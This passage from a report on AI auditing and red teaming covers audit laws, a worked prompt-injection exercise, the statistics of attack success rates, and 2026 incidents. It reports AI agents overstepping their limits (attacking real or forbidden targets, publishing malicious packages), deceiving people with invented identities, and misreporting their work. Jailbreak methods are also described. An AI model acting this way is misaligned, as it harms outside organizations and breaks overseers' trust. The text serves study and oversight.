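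State laws go further, though most of them don't yet require an audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check what they say. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

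Illinois added that obligation with SB 315, enacted in 2026. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for catastrophic risks and update it annually, which gives the auditor something definite to check. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on this one. Unlike New York City's law on hiring software, SB 315 puts the audit duty on the company that can fix the problems an audit finds.

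California's two newer measures, also from 2026, concern the auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for organizations that verify AI developers' claims. AB 1405 creates a public register and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. A register can exclude obviously unqualified auditors, but it will do little to improve audits until the standards exist. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

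### Payment, choice and publication

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts access and computing credit for its evaluations, but no money. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR's work still depends on developers inviting it back. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledged that it knew it might discourage companies from calling in investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

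The choice of auditor may therefore matter more than the fee. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors, and could replace a critical one with a milder one when their agreements end. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an official body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

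Some standardization is possible without a law. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), every participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Requiring the same kinds of material from every developer makes it harder for one to negotiate to keep an awkward subject out of the assessment. Each participant still decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

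Developers have conceded the least on what auditors may publish. Under the sample contract clauses that OpenAI published in 2025, unreleased models, their output, and anything an assessor creates or discovers by using them are confidential, as are the terms of the agreement. An auditor who found a dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model under such a contract would need the developer's written permission to tell anyone.

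Later arrangements were looser in some respects. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions, and it reported no such removals beyond those marked in the text. For the pilot on OpenAI's monitoring during the same weeks, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

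Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a flaw in a monitoring system could help an attacker or an AI agent that read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, and publish a shorter version for everyone else. A regulator could then compare the two to see whether the company had removed sensitive details or unfavorable findings.

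## What does red teaming find?

A red team can often start with less than an auditor needs, because it needs only a system to attack and a way to tell when that system has failed. Its findings tend to be concrete, such as an input that produced a dangerous answer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's in-house team, which had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. The paper breaks each attack down into the system attacked, the person the testers imitate, the methods used, the weakness exploited and the resulting harm.

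### One exercise, step by step

One of their examples is an assistant that summarizes a user's e-mail. With invented figures, an exercise on it might go like this:

1. The team chooses a harm and imagines who would cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to possible attacks, so that the findings relate to real risks. Here a scammer, who can send the user e-mail but can't log in to the account, wants the assistant to put a malicious link in its summary.
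2. The testers prepare 200 e-mails that contain hidden instructions to the assistant. They write some by hand and use a program to produce variations.
3. They run the assistant on each e-mail and judge the summaries. A program can check whether the link appears. If the harm were dangerous medical advice, they would need a doctor.
4. They record every input, output and setting, including the model's version, so that others can repeat the attack. A model may answer the same input differently each time, so they also run the successful e-mails again to see how reliably they work.
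5. The developer repairs the fault, perhaps by removing hidden text before the model reads the e-mail. At Microsoft the red team only finds faults, and the engineers responsible for the product repair them.
6. The team attacks again. Before the repair 30 of the 200 e-mails worked, and now only 2 do. But when the testers write 100 new e-mails, 12 of them work. The repair blocked the known wording and left much of the weakness in place.

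Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of this kind break-fix cycles. Microsoft used them to make its Phi-3 language models safer.

The user a red team imagines need not be malicious. Microsoft's testers have played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds to someone who mentions self-harm. In another operation, they asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries without specifying anyone's sex, generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the people by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to obtain it, yet most research on attacks assumes a hostile user.

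### The attack success rate

Red teams usually summarize their results as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful / all attempts

In the e-mail example, the rate was 15% before the repair. Afterwards, it was 1% for the old e-mails and 12% for the new ones. Even 1% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 100, that is about 63%.

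The attack success rate depends on who or what judges the answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported this rate. In 39 papers, the researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. In 35 they used a general language model with written instructions, in 14 they searched the answers for phrases typical of a refusal, and in 13 they had people judge the answers. Many papers combined several of these methods. Only five developed their own definition of harm.

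Each kind of judge makes characteristic mistakes. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic judges on 1,040 answers, 48 of which one of the researchers had labelled as successful attacks. The search for refusal phrases missed 7 of the 48. It also counted 27 other answers as successes, because it accepts any answer without such a phrase, even an obvious joke. A moderation program from OpenAI missed 35 of the 48 and counted 45 others as successes. Most of those 45 were refusals, often to requests about bombs or other weapons. Disagreements between judges are one reason success rates from different studies are hard to compare.

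### A language model as the red team

Two experiments from 2022 shaped the later practice. In one, Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the search (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). They used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, to write test questions for a chatbot that DeepMind had built on Gopher itself. Given the heading "List of questions to ask someone", Gopher wrote half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model judged the answers.

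The judge classed 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased, so these are suspected faults more than confirmed ones. Only 2.3% of the automated questions were offensive, compared with 36% in an earlier collection that paid workers had written to provoke chatbots. The automated questions therefore mainly tested how the chatbot responded to inoffensive questions.

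To find harder questions, the researchers trained the question-writing model further, rewarding it when its questions drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A high success rate can therefore come from exploiting one weakness repeatedly.

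Perez and colleagues also searched the half-million replies for leaked training text, which they defined as any run of 13 words that also appeared in the training data. They found it in 1,709 replies. In 821 of those, the run occurred exactly once in the training data, so deduplication could not have removed it.

The 821 cases do not all prove memorization from a single copy. Some may be chance matches, because thirteen words is well below the 50-token minimum that Cooper defends. Slightly altered copies elsewhere in the data may also have contributed.

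Contact details are harder to guess. The researchers had Gopher write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, did the same for other personal details, and searched the training data for whatever the chatbot gave out:

| Detail | Replies containing one | Different ones | Also in the training data | In the training data exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
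| E-mail address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| US social security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | not reported |

The 72 phone numbers included real mobile numbers. Of the 32 social security numbers, 31 looked fake and one was possibly real. A few of the matches may be coincidences, but a person whose number the chatbot gives out gets unwanted calls either way. The chatbot almost always gave rarer numbers in the wrong context, for instance as its own. About 200 of the numbers belonged to helplines, and the chatbot sometimes directed people to a suicide hotline for no good reason.

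Red teaming can expose leaks that deduplication leaves behind, at least when the team can search the training data. It also showed where deduplication might have been stricter. One offensive joke that the chatbot told occurred 546 times in the training data, and its punchline is far too short for the usual 50-token rule to catch. Perez and colleagues suggest deleting such material before training the next model and blocking phone numbers that are rare in the data. The experiment shows that red teaming can detect these problems, but it did not test the proposed fixes.

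### A crowd as the red team

In the other experiment, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 US crowd workers attack Anthropic's models. The workers made 38,961 attempts, each a conversation in which they tried to get the assistant to say something harmful. At every turn they saw two possible answers and picked the worse one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They did not know which model they were talking to. There were three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights) and four types:

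- A plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it the format.
- A prompted model, with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- A model with rejection sampling. For each turn it wrote 16 answers, and a scoring model passed on the two it rated least harmful.
- A model trained by reinforcement learning to earn high ratings from the same scoring model.

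On average, the workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, although earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that such prompts made models much less toxic. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues noticed that they often stayed harmless by being evasive.

The best-known result is that larger models trained by reinforcement learning were harder to attack, while the other three types showed no such trend. This result is based on the scoring model's ratings, which the reinforcement-learning models had been trained to maximize. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. Those ratings are also imperfect, since the original workers and three other people who reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations agreed only moderately about which attacks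 had succeeded.

Almost half of the attacks, 17,739, targeted the largest prompted model, and the workers' choices in those conversations became training data for the scoring model used in both of the better-protected types. The workers then attacked the better-protected models and found them less harmful on average, but still capable of many harmful answers.

Ganguli and colleagues identified 916 attempts to get personal information. Some of the addresses in the answers were plainly invented, but the researchers could not easily verify the social security and driving licence numbers by hand. Perez and colleagues could classify most of their numbers by comparing them with the training data. Without that comparison, a red team can show that a model will give out what looks like a private detail, but not that the detail leaked from the training data.

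### What different red teams tend to find

Perez's team could test half a million questions because a program wrote them, while Ganguli's team depended on what crowd workers thought to try. The main kinds of red team differ roughly as follows:

| Red team | Tends to find | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Combinations of weaknesses, and errors that only a specialist would recognize | Few people and few attempts |
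| Paid crowds | Offensive or unethical answers in ordinary conversation | A few workers do most of it, and many repeat what pays |
| Automated generation | Rare failures, and how often each occurs | Repetition of whatever works, and mistakes by the automatic judge |
| Public events | Failures tied to a particular language, culture or use | Little time, and participants of mixed experience |

These tendencies come from separate exercises on different systems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In the Anthropic experiment, about 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks. Pay depended on the number of conversations, so some workers used a fill-in-the-blank request for insults that they could repeat endlessly. No worker tried to get the models to write a harmful program, although the models had been trained on computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that a model would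 produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the workers' data. The workers may also have lacked the chemistry knowledge to tell whether a recipe for a drug or a bomb would work.

Expert knowledge matters most when no single weakness is enough for an attack. In July 2025, specialists from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. A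 crowd worker chatting with the agent would have been very unlikely to discover this combination.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple attacks often work as well as those that require access to a model's internals, and sometimes better. One model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same requests were written on an image. In another operation, the team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component through which an attacker could reach internal systems. The product's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testing the AI model alone would have missed this weakness because it was in ordinary software.

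Microsoft also uses PyRIT, a free toolkit that automatically generates attacks, varies them and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it lets the team cover far more risks, but they still rely on specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Expertise in company teams varies, though. Most of the practitioners in China interviewed for *Organization Matters* had been red teaming for less than a year.

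Public red-teaming events bring in testers from outside AI companies. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped organize in late 2024. The first, part of a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers picked testers for the second event, on office software, from the 30 highest scorers. In the third, held with Singapore's government, testers looked for bias in nine countries and languages and produced material for new benchmarks.

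Kennedy and colleagues argue that public red-teaming exercises reveal harms that developers' own categories overlook, which is plausible for a bias that only a native speaker would notice. But they don't say how many flaws were found or repaired, so their account is better evidence that public exercises are feasible than that they find more flaws.

Red teaming has also become harder for experts since 2022. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, which gets round a model's safety rules on almost any subject. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. By the end of 2025, AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

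### Attacks that nobody ordered

With AI agents, a red team can also look for harm that no user requested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave the model security exercises in a simulated environment that permitted only certain targets. The filters that normally block cyberattacks were off. AISI counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack on a forbidden target. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips harmful code into software that other people will install.

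Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model carried out these attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, though in a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

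AISI lists this exercise under "Red Team", but no tester was trying to talk the model into misbehaving, so these percentages are not attack success rates in the usual sense.

The instructions explain some of the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A real supervisor might have said no. But the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. In some runs, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope and justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

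AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If it reasoned that the targets weren't real, the 29.2% could overstate what it would do on the open internet. Separate evidence shows that agents can attack real targets without permission. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI exercise in July. Most of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

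By contrast, OpenAI reports in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better in most work and still behave worse in a rare situation. OpenAI's simulation drew on everyday coding work, while AISI looked for one kind of failure in cyberattack exercises with the filters off. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends using red teaming to identify failures and field tests to learn how common they are in regular use.

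In a newer AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026). AISI had told the models to break in, so this test measured their ability and not whether they stay within bounds. The result suggests how much damage an unauthorized attack could do, although the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

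### A release that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September it confirmed that it had cancelled the release because internal testing found that the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had improved in some respects, such as "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

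Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds details from the Wall Street Journal's original report. In some tests the model carried on without asking the user for permission, or relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had or hadn't done.

Jain described the faults but not the tests. Neither account includes the number of tests, the failure rates or the names of the testers, and Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024 that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. If OpenAI's testers searched for situations that would cause unauthorized actions, they were red teaming, but a fixed set of tasks with a pass mark would be closer to an internal audit. Jain mentioned a "bar", which suggests a pass mark, but a company can also set a bar for red-team results. The only safe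 description is internal safety testing that may have included red teaming.

The findings evidently influenced the decision, but OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and it was about to apologize to Australia because OpenAI's models had accessed government websites without authorization. OpenAI might have made a different decision from the same test results in a quieter month.

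Withholding a model protects customers from its faults but does not fix them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the models the company released next. According to the passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI had found that these models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and had adjusted what they refuse. They scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and the models it released seven weeks later still had a form of that fault.

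## What does red teaming miss?

A system may still be unsafe even if a red team finds nothing. Statistics can quantify how much evidence of safety a clean result provides, but only under assumptions that rarely hold when someone is attacking the system.

### What 1,000 clean tries can show

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 requests, picked at random from the kind its users send, and get no harmful answers. If each request independently has the same chance p of producing one, the chance of 1,000 clean answers is (1 − p)^1000. For p = 0.3%, that is

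0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

If 1,000 tries produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. At a rate of 0.3%, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. The upper limit after n clean tries is about 3/n, so testers who want to rule out a failure rate above one in a million need about three million clean tries.

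An attacker can also keep trying, and at 0.3% per try has an even chance of success after about 230 tries.

Both calculations assume that the tries are independent, which red-team attempts often aren't. If a team writes 50 versions of each of 20 attacks, it has 1,000 prompts. But if all the versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only 20 tries, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 14%. Ganguli's crowd workers created this problem when they reused a fill-in-the-blank request.

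Attackers also don't pick their requests at random. A model might give harmful answers only when a request ends in one particular string of nonsense characters. Ordinary users would almost never type that string, so a random test would correctly measure a failure rate close to zero, but an attacker who found it could make the model fail every time. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites work by Zou and colleagues on a program that searches for such endings automatically and found some that worked on a range of models.

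Spelda and Stritecky compare the general problem to testing ordinary software. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of paths through it, so 30 decisions can produce more than a billion paths. Testers can run only a sample of them. To predict the program's reliability from that sample, they must make an assumption they cannot check about how errors are spread over the remaining paths. The same applies to a language model's possible inputs. Spelda and Stritecky argue that no number of break-fix cycles produces a guarantee.

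A clean red-teaming result may also no longer hold if someone changes the model. According to research that Spelda and Stritecky cite, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo a model's safety training, and even harmless examples can weaken it. Red teaming a model before its developer publishes the weights therefore reveals little about the altered copies that others make.

A limited sample of tests cannot support a promise about all future use, and this is equally true of red teaming, benchmarks and audits that sample a model's behaviour. A model with a clean result may still be safe. Developers can also make attacks harder. Spelda and Stritecky mention evidence that filtering a model's inputs and outputs does this, although filters can't guarantee safety either.

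### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

When a red team does find failures, it often reports an attack success rate. Readers compare that rate with others, and a developer may say that its new model has a lower rate than the old one or a competitor's. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, argues that many such comparisons have no sound basis. Two rates are comparable only if they are meant to measure the same thing and both measure it accurately. In practice, they often differ in the number of tries, the harms tested or the judge.

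One paper they examined, by Huang and colleagues, reported that a new attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older attack. Huang's team generated one answer per request for the older attack. For the new attack, they generated 392, used a scoring program to choose the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that answer was harmful. A request that gets a harmful answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. The new attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

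Two sets of harmful requests can have the same average success rate for one try but very different rates over many tries. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If instead each of the 100 requests succeeds one time in five, the rate for one try is again 20%, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries.

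The researchers saw something similar when they repeated part of Huang's experiment on two Llama 2 models, varying how randomly the models chose words. The success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose with the randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a slight chance to others that had almost none before.

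Repeating a request can therefore look as effective as a sophisticated attack. With 50 tries per request at a very random setting, the researchers got harmful answers from the smaller Llama 2 model for 83% of a set of requests, without using a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreaks on that model, also with about 50 tries, and reported success rates of 88% for the best and less than 60% for most of the others. The two experiments used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable.

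The choice of harms can also distort a success rate. Chu's team wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those rules prohibits. The Microsoft researchers judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering only one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy. Much of that figure may reflect models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

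The judge can make two equally safe systems look different even if it is equally accurate on both. If a judge flags a share t of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the rate it reports will on average be

reported rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. With 1,000 answers per system, the numbers work out as follows:

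| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |

A reader would conclude that System A is safer, when the judge just has a higher bar for calling A's answers harmful. Judges treat real models unevenly too. Other researchers noticed that two of their judges often marked a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake the judges rarely made with other models.

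Red teams can correct for this if they have people label a sample of answers from each system and use it to estimate t and f. Rearranging the formula gives

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For System A, t is 0.76 and f is 0.16, so the true rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 50%. For System B, t is 0.90 and f is 0.30, and the true rate is also 50%. The correction needs separate labels for each system, and the Microsoft researchers found that studies rarely check their judges this way. The correction also assumes that the labellers agree on what counts as harmful.

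### Vague aims, narrow targets and weak teams

Other critics object to how organizations run red teaming and what they do with the results. Feffer and colleagues compared six red teaming exercises and reviewed 104 research papers. The exercises' aims ranged from finding specific national security threats to finding anything "harmful", and the testers' resources also varied widely. Crowd workers and members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers mentioned six or seven months of red teaming before release.

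Of the 104 papers, 83 covered harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Only 33 covered harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information or training data, and 14 covered both kinds. A developer that followed the literature would therefore have had much more guidance on offensive text than on privacy.

Feffer and colleagues also found no common standard for reporting. Organizers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and often described their repairs in too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they were adequate. All six exercises revealed problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming can become an "approval-stamping process", and that treating it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that doesn't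 make anyone safer.

Their review relied on public documents from 2024 or earlier, and they acknowledge that companies may do more in private. Developers sometimes withhold a model after internal testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, though not necessarily because of red teaming.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that most teams attack a finished model and neglect the software around it, the people who use it and the decisions that led to it. The paper recommends starting before anyone builds the model, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continuing until the system is retired, when old logs and training data may still contain private information. During operation, for example, a team might check whether a monitoring program raises so many false alarms that staff have stopped reading them.

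The paper has no new data, but the outdated component that Bullwinkel's team found in a video-processing product supports its argument. A broader search, however, is harder to organize and finish. Its advocates concede that it would require changes across a whole organization and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI systems, whose behaviour is partly random.

Even a well-chosen target doesn't help if managers don't want to hear about faults. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. One tester recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the defenders win.

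Another tester's team broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors that supplied it with data. The defenders could not fix the weakness, which was in the system's basic design. The team's leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

The interviews also describe large differences in numbers and rank between testers and developers. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said that his firm aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety because, he said, regulators go after the worst offender and extra safety spoils the product for customers. Testers who worked closely with developers knew how the model had been trained, so they tended to look for faults that followed from the training and came up with fewer new ideas.

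Seventeen interviews in one country can show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. The researchers found some participants through other participants, and several worked at universities, where they had more freedom. Still, the interviews show how a company can truthfully report that it red-teamed a product even when its managers limited what the team could find.

### Red teaming as discovery

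Red teaming doesn't have to measure anything, which is the best reply to the statistical criticisms. *Comparison requires valid measurement* itself exempts exercises that serve as an "existence proof", that is, they find examples of a failure without estimating how often it happens. If a tester gets a chatbot to reveal a real person's phone number and can do it again, the developer knows there is something to fix, regardless of how many other attempts failed or whether another team would have counted them differently.

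Feffer and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. In all six exercises they studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They want developers to keep using it, with clearer aims and better reports.

Developers still have to fix the weaknesses that red teaming finds. Feffer and colleagues found that developers had said little in public about the many published attacks on their models, and that most of the weaknesses remained. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal training data. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, then published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and banned it in the terms of use only after the paper was published.

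Red teams can also measure how hard a system is to break, as AISI did when it timed its experts' search for a universal jailbreak. A longer search means that attackers need more effort, but not that the system is safe. The time also depends on the experts' skill, so the measure works best when the same team tests successive models.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of AI agents harmed or endangered outsiders. Most were tests of ability more than strict red teaming, since the testers told the agent to attack a simulated target and watched how far it got. But as in red teaming, the testers switched off the usual safeguards and left the model free to look for weaknesses.

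After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. In each of the six, the model's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

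In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company, so it attacked the real one, took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers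 gave the year as 2026.

In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed any of them until the review in July. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 random records would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The low rate doesn't show that the models are safe, because most of the runs may never have given them a path to the internet. Four of the six came from a single scenario.

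In AISI's July incident, by contrast, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, taking 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

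In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

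Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such actions, compared with one of 35 for Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. This error can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

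Both incidents support the argument that testers should examine the whole system, not just the model. Anthropic and Irregular had not checked every route to the internet, and neither they nor AISI had monitoring designed to detect in real time that an agent was leaving the exercise. AISI found out because its general security software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

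In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since the models had false information about where they were. In a later, harsher assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had tested these models before the incidents came to light, but had missed their willingness to keep attacking, which appeared under an accidental combination of conditions.

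### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its staff found the first suspicious records. Reuters reports that tests by outside partners stayed on hold for several weeks and had resumed by 31 August with new safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also suspended some of its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks, and most of its reinforcement learning has since resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic introduced new rules for outside testers, planned changes to containment and monitoring, and moved 150 product engineers, mainly to security work.

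AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert. It now requires a reason for giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test, and is building finer controls over what they can reach. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Both organizations planned independent reviews by METR. METR (2026) also checked its own tests and, in an initial scan, found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside the tests.

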